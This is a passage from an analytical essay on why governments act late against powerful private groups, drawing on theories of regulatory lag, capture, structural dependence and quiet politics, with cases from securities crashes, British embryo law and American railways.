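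The fourth premise is the weakest, since most technologies spend years in a stage where their effects are partly understood and they are not yet entrenched. Croy points out that in 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a new process usually pollutes through materials and energy flows that scientists already understand, so regulators can often predict the risk. Prediction is harder when the mechanism of harm is new. For example, industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when scientists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer.

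If that is right, the dilemma explains less about private power than about chemicals. The ways a trading monopoly could cause harm were hardly new in 1765, which may be one reason the House of Commons opened its inquiry into the East India Company only a year after the Company gained the right to tax Bengal. With Standard Oil, too, people were mostly uncertain about how long its dominance would last, not about what a monopoly could do.

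### Laws that arrive several versions late

The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and his colleagues argue that rules come late because technologies change faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies find it harder to revise their rules, and courts take years to decide. They call this the pacing problem. It leaves some activities under rules written for older technology and others without any rules. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting up because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years.

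Suppose that a rule takes six years to write and that the product it governs is replaced by a new version every three years. The rule arrives two versions late. If the product is replaced every year instead, the rule arrives six versions late, even though the legislature is no slower. The delay matters only where the rule depends on details that change between versions, which is another argument for the looser drafting that Obidzinski and Deffains analysed.

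*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post that connects the two ideas, also lists growing government dysfunction as a political cause. But a legislature that could pass a law in a week would still face Collingridge's problem, because it would not know what to put in the law.

### Attention

Governments can also know about a problem, have the means to deal with it, and leave it alone for years because they are busy. The political scientist John Kingdon studied this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that run more or less separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have been developing, and the political mood, which changes with elections and public opinion. A major law becomes likely when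 the three come together. Kingdon called this moment a policy window and thought it usually closes quickly.

Some policy windows open on a schedule, as when the East India Company's charter came up for renewal in 1813, and others open because of a shock. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, calls a financial crisis "a paradigmatic focusing event", one that fills the news and makes the public demand a response. In this theory, the shock largely determines when a law passes, and its content comes from existing proposals. The theory is hard to refute because a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than before.

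Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made the idea of scarce attention easier to test. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that Congress can deal with only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to specialist committees, agencies and the groups that deal with them. Policy on those subjects hardly changes for years. Then one of them attracts general attention, outsiders join in, and policy changes a lot in a short time. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

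Their best-known evidence comes from budgets. If officials adjusted spending smoothly to many small, independent pieces of information, the yearly percentage changes should form something close to a bell curve. With their colleague James True, Baumgartner and Jones collected the yearly changes in categories of American federal spending since 1947. They found a tall peak of very small changes, few moderate ones, and many more huge ones than a bell curve allows. The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis,

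κ = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean change and σ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Take an invented programme whose budget, over a century, rises by 1 per cent in 49 years and falls by 1 per cent in 49, with one rise of 50 per cent and one fall of 50 per cent. Its kurtosis is about 48.

Budgets may change unevenly because events do. A war, for example, requires a large increase in spending however attentive officials have been. But Jones and other colleagues later compared different institutions and found the pattern weaker in elections and strongest in budgets, where a decision has to pass through the most procedure, which suggests that institutions add some unevenness of their own. The budget figures don't show whether the big changes came late, however. A government that doubled its spending on a threat the day it appeared would produce the same fat tail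 as one that ignored the threat for twenty years before doing the same.

### Three centuries of market crashes

Securities markets have a long enough record to show when new laws arrive. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), written for a conference on whether computers would change the regulation of share trading, Banner doubted that they would. In the winter of 1791–92, speculators ran express stagecoaches between New York and Philadelphia to profit from price differences, and traders later took up the telegraph and the telephone as soon as they could. Banner found no burst of new regulation that anyone could plausibly trace to these inventions. Someone who believes in the pacing problem could read this as a lag, but would then have to name some harm from the telegraph that needed a new rule.

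Banner argues that crashes produced regulation. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after that year's crash, and the federal securities acts of the early 1930s followed the crash of 1929. He gives the following dates for eighteenth-century England.

| Falling prices | Parliament considers new regulation |
|---|---|
| 1720 | early 1720s |
| 1733–34 | 1733–34 |
| 1746–48 | 1746 |
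| 1753–56 | 1756 |
| 1758–62 | none listed |
| early 1770s | 1771 and 1773 |

The proposals match falls in prices well, but a little less closely than Banner says. He writes that every English proposal came immediately after a sustained decline, but the 1746 proposal came in the first year of a three-year fall, and the longest fall on the list led to no proposal. Prices also fell so often that some proposals would have coincided with a fall by chance. Falling years, together with the year after each fall, make up a little over 40 per cent of the period from 1720 to 1773. If six proposals were dated at random, all six would land in those years less than 1 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, although the proposals of 1771 and 1773 were probably not independent of each other.

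Banner attributes the pattern to shifts in political support rather than to ignorance. English and American writers have distrusted speculators for as long as markets have existed, on the grounds that they deceive people, influence policy and produce nothing. A pamphlet of 1697 said that share dealing distracted merchants from their trades. Thomas Jefferson complained in August 1791, before the crash, that ships lay idle while their owners gambled their capital on stocks. While prices rise, too many people are making money for such complaints to succeed, but many of them change sides when prices fall. In these cases, people recognised the problem early, and the crash shortened the decision lag by removing opposition that nobody had needed to organise.

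The dates alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a crash also reveals the information that Collingridge's argument requires and attracts the attention that Kingdon's requires. They also cannot show how often a crash leads to a law, because Banner started with the laws and looked back for crashes. He calls the pattern a trend and says that some crashes were not followed by a law and some laws were not preceded by a crash, but he doesn't count either. The East India Company's insolvency fits the pattern, but no comparable shock preceded the Sherman Act.

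Romano provides such a count for American banking. She took three crises from the economic literature (1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10) and twenty-five important banking statutes of 1927 to 2010 from a list compiled by the federal deposit insurer. She classed a statute as crisis-driven if Congress enacted it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten statutes qualified and fifteen did not, so most of the laws were passed outside these periods. But the periods cover only 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often during them as at other times.

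In one statistical test, Romano checks whether the years with crisis-driven statutes fall in a random order, and finds strong evidence that they do not (z = −4.06). This result is less informative than it looks, because a statute can be crisis-driven only if it falls in a crisis period, so these statutes would bunch together whatever caused them. Her second test avoids the problem by pooling all twenty-five statutes and estimating whether a crisis year is more likely to contain one. The coefficient of 1.35 means the odds are nearly four times as high in a crisis year. Romano says that neither test establishes a cause.

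Her conclusion also depends on which laws count as important. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, use a different list of statutes and question the common view that crises drive American financial law. Romano considers their list unsuitable for her purpose. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), which covers laws from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, accepts that unpredictable events drive financial lawmaking but treats crises as only one kind of such event. Outside the United States, *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* tests the same theory on more than 2,000 episodes of scandal from 26 countries over two centuries.

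*How Well Does Financial Regulation Work?*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking summary of research on two hundred years of scandals and rules, supports the idea that rules follow scandals. More surprisingly, it also reports that new rules predict more corporate misconduct later. Firms may be adapting to the rules and moving into unregulated areas. But part of the effect may come from how misconduct is measured. Regulators rely on explicit rules to identify it, so a country with more rules will tend to record more of it.

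### Hasty law or no law

If crises do bring laws forward, legislators will often be writing them when the problem is hardest to understand. Romano calls the result the "iron law of financial regulation". Legislators who want to be re-elected must act in a crisis, before they can know what caused it. Because a bill can fail at many stages, the new law is then hard to change, as the old one was. The next crisis adds more rules. The American Banking Act of 1933 was 37 pages long, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main response to the financial crisis of 2007–10, was 848.

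In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano argues that legislators who have to act quickly adopt ready-made solutions and leave open-ended decisions to agencies. This is close to what Kingdon's theory would predict. Much of the thinking therefore happens after the vote, when fewer people are watching. Her later article finds that crisis-driven statutes contain more regulation than others and that more regulation follows them, although one of the three crises had a considerably smaller effect. More regulation is not necessarily worse, and Romano does not claim that it is. She wants Congress to review financial laws periodically and comprehensively.

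The crisis may not fully explain the difference either. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* reports that the Congresses that passed crisis-driven laws tended to have more liberal members, and such members might have wanted stricter rules even without a crisis.

John Coffee, another American law professor, thinks that critics of crisis legislation compare it with careful laws that would never have existed. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a latent group, a large number of people who share an interest but are too scattered to organise. Investors are such a group, and the smaller, richer financial industry normally defeats them. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to take on the work of organising them, and a reform passes. Then the public loses interest and the industry recovers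 its influence. Agencies implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve", and in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) he traces it to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares in 1720.

Romano's fifteen statutes from quieter times show that Congress does pass banking laws without a crisis. Coffee could reply that his claim concerns reforms the industry opposes, and Romano agrees that laws passed in normal times occasionally reduce regulation a little. They disagree more sharply about rules made in a crisis, which Romano expects to last and Coffee expects to erode. Both can be partly right if the text of a law survives while its enforcement weakens. Coffee's evidence from Dodd-Frank fits this pattern, since regulators considerably relaxed its rules on executive pay within two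 years of its passage. The Sherman Act also remained law despite weak enforcement in its early years.

Coffee also responds to Romano on the quality of reforms, arguing that a reform's flaws usually disappear quickly as the industry works to weaken it. This is reassuring only if the industry objects to the parts of the law that are actually flawed, and he gives no reason to expect that.

### British embryo research, 1978 to 1990

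The British law on embryo research is unusual because it set a limit long before anyone could break it. In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born after in vitro fertilisation. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended that a statutory authority license clinics and laboratories, and that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. Parliament enacted both proposals in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. At the time, researchers could keep embryos alive for little more than a week. Two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, first grew them for twelve or thirteen days in 2016, and they stopped because of the limit.

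Whether this was quick depends on which event it is measured from. The Act came twelve years after the first IVF birth, which is longer than Congress took to pass the Sherman Act after the Standard Oil trust agreement. But the limit came twenty-six years before the research it restricts.

Collingridge's second premise fails here because the main objection was to the act of growing embryos for three weeks, so the committee did not need to forecast its consequences. Around the fifteenth day a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, and many people regarded this as the beginning of an individual. A limit based on that belief needs no evidence of later harm. It is also easy to apply, because it only requires counting fourteen days. By contrast, *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology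 and synthetic biology among fields so loosely defined that a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

The case fits Kingdon better, if a focusing event need not be a disaster. A healthy baby attracted enough attention to put the subject on the agenda. Embryo research also faced a political threat in 1985, when the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill that would have ended it. The bill passed its second reading by 238 votes to 66, but its opponents used up the time available for it. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. Scientists now had a good reason to want a law, because a licence with a fixed limit was much better for them than a ban.

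Parliament probably succeeded partly because no powerful industry yet existed. British IVF in 1984 was a small field of hospital doctors, university researchers and a few private clinics, and none of them could withhold anything the state needed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that research is generally easier to control than technology already in use, because public bodies fund much of it and the researchers know one another. In the early 1970s, for example, biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while experts assessed the risks. Researchers also gave up almost nothing by accepting the fourteen-day limit, since no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long.

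But the United States began in much the same position and passed no such law. An ethics board advising the federal government proposed the same fourteen-day limit in 1979, before the country had a successful IVF clinic. Congress never enacted it. In 1996 Congress prohibited federal funding for research that destroys embryos and left privately funded work to the states. So the absence of an industry cannot have been enough to produce the British law. Britain also had a committee whose proposal was ready when ministers wanted one, a government that largely controlled the parliamentary timetable, and researchers who feared harsher restrictions. One comparison cannot show which of these mattered most.

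After the 2016 experiments came close to the limit, some scientists began to argue for a longer one. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond fourteen days from its list of prohibited work. British researchers still had to obey the Act, but the limit was now holding back research, which it had not done in 1990.

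## How private groups delay or shape the rules, and what counters them

Parliament faced no powerful industry when it limited embryo research in 1990. Governments usually have more difficulty with an established group, which can delay a rule or change its content. The group may capture officials, or it may benefit from structural dependence, as the East India Company seems to have done in 1773. It may also win because voters are not watching, which the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics. These problems need different remedies, although people often call them all "capture". Stricter rules on political donations might reduce capture, for example, but they would not help a government that cannot do without a particular bank.

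### Capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He had earlier studied electric utilities with Claire Friedland and, as ProMarket (2022) recounts, found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. He therefore considered what an industry might want from the state, and identified subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Barriers are often worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash.

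Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and fewer would change their vote over it, but a refiner with millions at stake had good reason to hire lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this logic of concentrated gains and diffuse costs to Mancur Olson, whose idea of latent groups Coffee later applied to investors.

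Stigler's most interesting evidence concerns trucks. By 1930 they carried about 4 per cent of freight between American cities, and railways had begun to fight them through state law. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared weight limits across the states, expecting railways to object less to trucks where the average rail haul was long, since trucks competed mainly on short trips. For four-wheel trucks, every extra 100 miles of average haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Together these factors account for half of the variation in four-wheel limits but only a quarter in six-wheel limits. Stigler calls all of them statistically significant, although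 his own figures for road quality and six-wheel trucks do not support this.

A government that acts early is not necessarily leading, as the truck laws suggest. Every state regulated the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s, when long-distance trucking was still small. Some acted early partly because an older and larger industry wanted them to.

Stigler's theory might suggest that a well-organised industry gets everything it asks for. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained why it does not. In the usual form of his model, a politician's support M falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and increases with the industry's profit π. The politician chooses the price at which

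(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p.

A politician who raises the price a little gains support from the industry but loses support among consumers. At the monopoly price, a further increase would add no profit, so it would gain no industry support and still lose consumer support. The politician therefore sets the price below the monopoly level, and even a captured government gives the industry less than it wants.

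Peltzman later also softened Stigler's claim about who benefits from regulation. He accepts that some rules improve health or safety but notes that they may still protect established firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The Dodd-Frank Act imposed expensive rules on banks that large banks could more easily afford, and many small banks left the market.

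That outcome helped the large banks, but it does not prove that they designed it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that contrary evidence could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
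3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having. The Texas truck limit comes close to passing their test. A limit meant to protect roads should depend on the truck and the road surface, not on how many railway stations the truck serves. But Stigler infers the railways' involvement from the rule's wording and does not document what they did to get it. Dodd-Frank's effect on small banks fails the third step unless someone can show that large banks worked to bring it about.

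### Structural dependence

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how governments depend on private investment. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to build factories and hire workers. A government can forbid an investment but cannot easily command one, and voters tend to punish it for unemployment. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, without anyone having to threaten them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies the idea to the social democratic government of Brandenburg and its dealings with Elon Musk, whose company Tesla opened a large factory there.

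Governments always need investment, but business does not always win. David Vogel made this point in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), noting that Congress passed many environmental, safety and consumer laws from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s over the objections of many companies. Governments' dependence on investment can explain such changes in business influence only if it varies between firms and over time.

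The bank rescues of 2008 show how structural power can vary. The British government wanted all the large banks to take new capital together. HSBC refused, and it could do so because most of its revenue came from other countries. Healthy American banks would need the goodwill of American regulators for years, so they could not credibly refuse, and taxpayers shared some of the profit when the banks recovered. *Structural power and bank bailouts* (Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) treats HSBC's refusal as a deliberate use of structural power, different both from lobbying and from the automatic restraint that Lindblom described. HSBC had this power because it depended on Britain less than other banks did, rather than because it was more important to the country.

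Governments can also depend on an industry that does not organise. Woll (2016) compares bank rescues in several countries and finds that finance had the most structural power when banks did not act collectively, which left governments to stabilise the economy. A government can depend on one industry while punishing another. After the financial crisis, Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept its arrangements with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its economy.

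### Quiet politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules differed widely, but in each country they matched what the managers of large firms wanted, whichever party governed. Culpepper attributes the managers' success mainly to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to campaign donations. Journalists also deferred to the managers, few other people understood the subject, and most voters did not care about it.

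The Dutch case shows how companies can gain from a rule that fails. In 1997 a committee under a former chief executive, Jaap Peters, produced forty recommendations on corporate governance. Pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on the committee, but unions did not. Companies mostly ignored the recommendations, and scholars of corporate finance cite the committee as a failure of self-regulation. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) recounts Culpepper's argument that the committee succeeded for managers, whose priority was to keep their takeover defences.

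Culpepper expects this influence to decline as an issue becomes more salient, meaning more important to the average voter relative to other issues, because journalists then learn the details and politicians see votes in opposing the industry. But an industry can still win when an issue is salient. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) describes how Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax by persuading voters that it would put small and medium-sized firms out of business.

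The idea of quiet politics adds to Kingdon's and Baumgartner and Jones's accounts of attention. An industry may write the rules for a subject during the years when legislators ignore it, so when a crisis comes, reformers start from a system the industry has already shaped.

Public attention also offers a rough way to tell the mechanisms apart. If an industry loses its influence as soon as voters start to care, it was relying on quiet politics. A government that still gives way at the height of a public row probably depends on the industry. Capture can survive attention less obviously, through the weak enforcement that Coffee expects after a crisis.

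### When beating the court is cheaper than obeying the law

Enforcement can also fail because a company finds it cheaper to subvert a court than to obey it. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that this happened in the United States after the Civil War. Large firms bribed judges and juries, influenced who became a judge, and hired lawyers who could delay a case for years. In the struggle for the Erie railway, Jay Gould won over the New York legislature by paying larger bribes to more of its members than Cornelius Vanderbilt did. Families of workers who died in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and roughly 40 per cent received nothing.

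Their model compares three ways of making a firm take precautions against accidents. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever an accident happens. Under negligence, it pays for an accident only if it had not taken precautions. Under regulation, an inspector fines it for not taking precautions, whether or not an accident happens.

Let S be the scale of the firm and C the cost of precaution per unit of scale, so that precaution costs SC in all. An accident has probability P₁ without precaution and P₂ with it. An inspector catches a careless firm with probability p, which is higher than P₁. The smallest fines that make precaution worthwhile are

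- SC/p under regulation,
- SC/P₁ under negligence,
- SC/(P₁ − P₂) under strict liability.

The regulator's fine can be small because the firm is likely to pay it. Strict liability needs the largest fine because even a careful firm sometimes has an accident and has to pay, which reduces its reward for being careful.

A firm can also pay X to escape a penalty, by bribery, intimidation or delay, and it will do so whenever the fine is larger than X. Suppose that C = 1, P₁ = 0.10, P₂ = 0.02, p = 0.5 and X = 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

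| Scale of firm | Cost of precaution | Fine under regulation | Fine under negligence | Fine under strict liability | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 125 | All three |
| 90 | 90 | 180 | 900 | 1,125 | Regulation and negligence |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Regulation |
| 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,500 | Nothing |

Under a strict liability fine of 2,500, the firm of scale 200 takes no precautions. Without them, it has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, after which it would pay 1,000 to defeat the court, so its expected cost is 100. With them, it would spend 200 and still have a 2 per cent chance of having to pay the 1,000, for a total of 220. Raising the fine to 10,000 changes nothing, because the firm would still defeat the court instead of paying it. An inspector who can fine the firm 500 does change its choice. Defeating the inspector would cost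 1,000, so the firm would rather pay the fine. Carelessness then has an expected cost of 250, so the firm spends 200 on precautions instead.

A drawback of regulation is that it makes every firm take the precaution, including those for which it does no good. If an accident does harm of 100 per unit of scale, regulation in this example is still better than doing nothing as long as the precaution is useful for at least one firm in eight.

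The argument depends heavily on when a firm pays for its influence. Glaeser and Shleifer describe a firm that builds up its power to intimidate in advance, but their results require it to pay only when a penalty falls due. If the firm of scale 200 had to pay in advance, it would compare the 1,000 that influence costs with the 200 that precautions cost, and would choose precautions as long as the court's fine was large enough. Regulation would then lose most of its advantage. This is a problem for the historical account, because companies pay in advance for influence over the choice of judges.

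In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a country should turn from courts to regulators as its companies grow, because the fines needed in court rise with the size of the firm while the cost of defeating a court does not. America did this between 1887 and 1917. But they concede that companies had become large enough to justify the change years, and possibly decades, earlier, so the government lags even in a theory where it eventually makes the right choice. They think reform had to wait until enough voters, working for large companies or living in cities, had suffered from the courts' failure themselves. Popular magazines that exposed corruption also helped, as did Theodore Roosevelt's rise.

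The last row of the table implies that where companies can easily defeat both judges and regulators, a new rule mostly creates opportunities for bribery. In 1992 Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission, but it could not stand up to large enterprises. It instead listed small firms such as bakeries as potential monopolists, and many paid bribes to get off the list. Poland did better in the same decade with strict securities rules and an independent commission, while securities markets collapsed in the Czech Republic, which relied on its courts.

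Shleifer (2010) extends the argument in *Efficient Regulation*, attributing the spread of regulation around the world to courts that do not settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* counters that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is always better. The objection applies more to Shleifer's broad claim than to the original model, which already allows for corrupt regulators. The published version of that model (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) also lets a country combine lawsuits with regulation.

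### American railways, 1887 to 1906

Railways are a good test because they were among the first very large American companies. A farmer who thought a freight rate unreasonable could sue, but the railway had better lawyers and more to lose, since one defeat would invite other claims. Several states set up commissions or fixed maximum rates in the 1870s. A Senate committee under William Windom reported on the problem in 1874, but Congress legislated only after the Supreme Court ruled in *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway Co. v. Illinois* (1886) that states could not regulate interstate rates.

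The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and stop giving rebates. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could enforce its orders only by going to court, where a railway could present evidence it had withheld from the Commission. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the Commission the power to set future rates. By a common count, the railways won fifteen of the sixteen Commission cases that the Court decided up to 1905.

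The Hepburn Act of 1906 allowed the Commission to set a maximum rate after a complaint, and the Commission's orders now took effect unless a court suspended them. A railway that knowingly disobeyed owed $5,000 for each offence, and each day counted as a separate offence. The model implies that a penalty should be modest and hard to escape, and this one came close. If Windom's report counts as federal notice, the decision lag was thirteen years and the enforcement lag was nineteen.

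The Commission's weakness before 1906 fits the model less well. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that a regulator may have to go to court, but they expect an organised regulator to be much harder to defeat than an individual victim, and the Commission was organised but still lost. The Act's vagueness about rates and the justices' unwillingness to read a large new power into it can explain the defeats without bribery. The model counts better lawyers and delay as subversion along with bribes, which makes it difficult to tell a court that a company has corrupted from one that honestly disagrees with the regulator.

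The historian Gabriel Kolko questioned whether Congress had acted against the railways. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), he argued that railway executives were the most important advocates of federal regulation from 1877 onwards. They had tried to end ruinous price wars by forming pools, in which rival lines divided traffic or revenue, but members kept cheating. A federal commission might hold rates steady and would be easier to deal with than a dozen hostile state legislatures.

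Kolko had some good evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the Commission's abolition. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Railways also supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on the rebates their largest customers had been demanding. Paul MacAvoy found in *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965) that railways kept to their agreed rates better after 1887, until the courts weakened the Commission.

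But the Act of 1887 also banned pooling, which many railways had wanted Congress to legalise. Edward Purcell's *Ideas and Interests* (1967) found that merchants and other shippers also pressed for regulation, and that businesses disagreed about what the law should contain. In 1905 the railways paid for a national publicity campaign against giving the Commission power over rates, which is hard to explain if they controlled it. The Commission's later decisions did not favour them much either. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argues that it left the railways short of capital by refusing the rate increases they asked for.

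By Carpenter and Moss's test, Kolko showed that many railways wanted some kind of regulation, but he did not show that they got the kind they wanted. Olney's letter is better evidence of capture than the origins of the Act are, though he was describing a commission that the courts had already made harmless.

Capture is easier to find several decades after the original law. Stigler wrote in 1971 that economists had complained about the Interstate Commerce Commission's favours to railways so often that the complaint had become a cliché. The Commission also controlled entry into interstate trucking from 1935. The number of licensed carriers fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to 16,000 in 1959, although traffic grew enormously and new firms kept applying. An agency can restrain an industry in one generation and protect it in another, so the date of the original law is a poor guide to whom it will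 eventually serve.

### Money that buys power that makes money

When a company can use its wealth to influence rules that then make it wealthier, the problem may grow while a government waits to act. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He argues that market power increases both a firm's ability to influence politics and its need to do so. Officials believe promises of future jobs from a company that is sure to survive, and a very profitable company has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

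Market power and political power form a vicious circle only if each increases the other strongly enough. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in market power increases a firm's political power by *a* per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in political power increases its market power by *b* per cent. An initial 1 per cent gain in market power then grows to 1/(1 − *ab*) per cent, provided *ab* is less than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total gain is only about 1.33 per cent, because each round adds less than the one before. If *ab* is 1 or more, the gain grows without limit.

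Zingales has evidence for separate parts of the circle but no estimate of this kind. He cites a finding that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. American authorities brought an average of 2.8 monopolisation cases a year between 2000 and 2014, down from 15.7 over the previous three decades, while most industries became more concentrated. Companies spend little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, about 0.02 per cent of its revenue. Zingales thinks large firms can get what they want cheaply because the public is disorganised and officials hope for jobs in business later. He may be right, but a company with little influence might also spend this little, so he needs evidence from outcomes.

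Zingales's main example of an outcome is the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Google. A leaked staff report concluded that the company had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners unanimously dropped the case. Zingales notes that employees of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between President Obama's first inauguration and October 2015. The visits do not meet the last step of Carpenter and Moss's test, because nobody has shown that they changed the commissioners' minds. Later events also suggest that enforcement was delayed rather than avoided. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, about seven years after the Commission closed its case, and in 2024 a federal court found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly.

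Zingales thinks firms should have some political power, because a state that faces no resistance may seize their property. He wants a balance, and expects it to depend on where political power comes from, who owns and finances the media, how independent judges and prosecutors are, how candidates pay for campaigns, and what people believe about business. By his account, the United States lost this balance in the late nineteenth century and needed about four decades of reform to restore it.

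### What pushes back

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith was more optimistic about how such a balance forms. In *American Capitalism* (1952) he argued that private power tends to produce countervailing power on the other side of the market. Large retailers bargain with large manufacturers, and workers in concentrated industries form unions. Glaeser and Shleifer extend this argument to politics, where a union can match a company's spending on lawyers and legislators.

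Countervailing power needs someone who has enough to gain from resisting and can organise. Weak groups often need the state's help, which American unions received through the Wagner Act of 1935. Galbraith also expected the mechanism to fail during inflation, when a seller with more customers than goods has little reason to bargain. Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful bargainers might share the gains between themselves and pass nothing on to the public. The Erie struggle was even worse, because two rich rivals only bid up the price of legislators' votes.

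Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, expected resistance from society as a whole. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he described a "double movement" in which governments extended markets to land, labour and money, and the people harmed demanded protection. For example, British reformers created a national labour market with the Poor Law of 1834, and by 1847 Parliament had limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours. Landowners and workers wanted protection for different reasons, and Polanyi thought this broad support explained why their demands succeeded in so many countries with different governments.

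Polanyi's theory almost guarantees a lag, since people do not resist a harm they have not yet felt. It also requires a state that can respond. Polanyi argued that in the 1920s and 1930s governments on the gold standard could not protect workers without endangering their currencies, and that fascism grew out of this deadlock. The pressure for protection may therefore be more predictable than its political result. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any social law can count as part of the countermovement and Polanyi did not say how soon it should arrive.

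Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), describe a race between the state and society that need not begin with a disaster. They call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. As a state becomes more capable, citizens organise to control it, and having that control makes them willing to let it become more capable still. Each side has most reason to keep up when the two are closely matched. Citizens may give up if the state is far ahead, and a capable state may never form if society is far ahead.

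In the race between state and society, a powerful company could be on either side. It may help citizens resist an overbearing government, as Zingales hopes, or it may weaken the officials whom citizens rely on to restrain the company. American railways weakened such officials somewhat before 1906. But voters could still change Congress, and Congress could strengthen the Interstate Commerce Commission, so the state was still able to restrain the railways.

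All these forms of resistance require people to know what a company is doing, which the company can sometimes prevent. According to Zingales, DuPont hid information and relied on trade secret law, delaying its liability for contaminating the water near its West Virginia factory by more than thirty years. Culpepper sees a related weakness in his own theory. He had expected journalists seeking a scoop to expose quiet politics, but public attention can restrain business only if people receive much the same news.

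## When governments strike early, and when they gain by waiting

Companies can delay government action by hiding information, as DuPont did. But even a fully informed government has to decide whether to confront a company now or later. If the company is likely to be much stronger in ten years, there is a case for acting while it is weak. If by then it will have sunk its money into mines or oil wells that it cannot move, the government may do better to wait.

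### Promises that a rising group cannot keep

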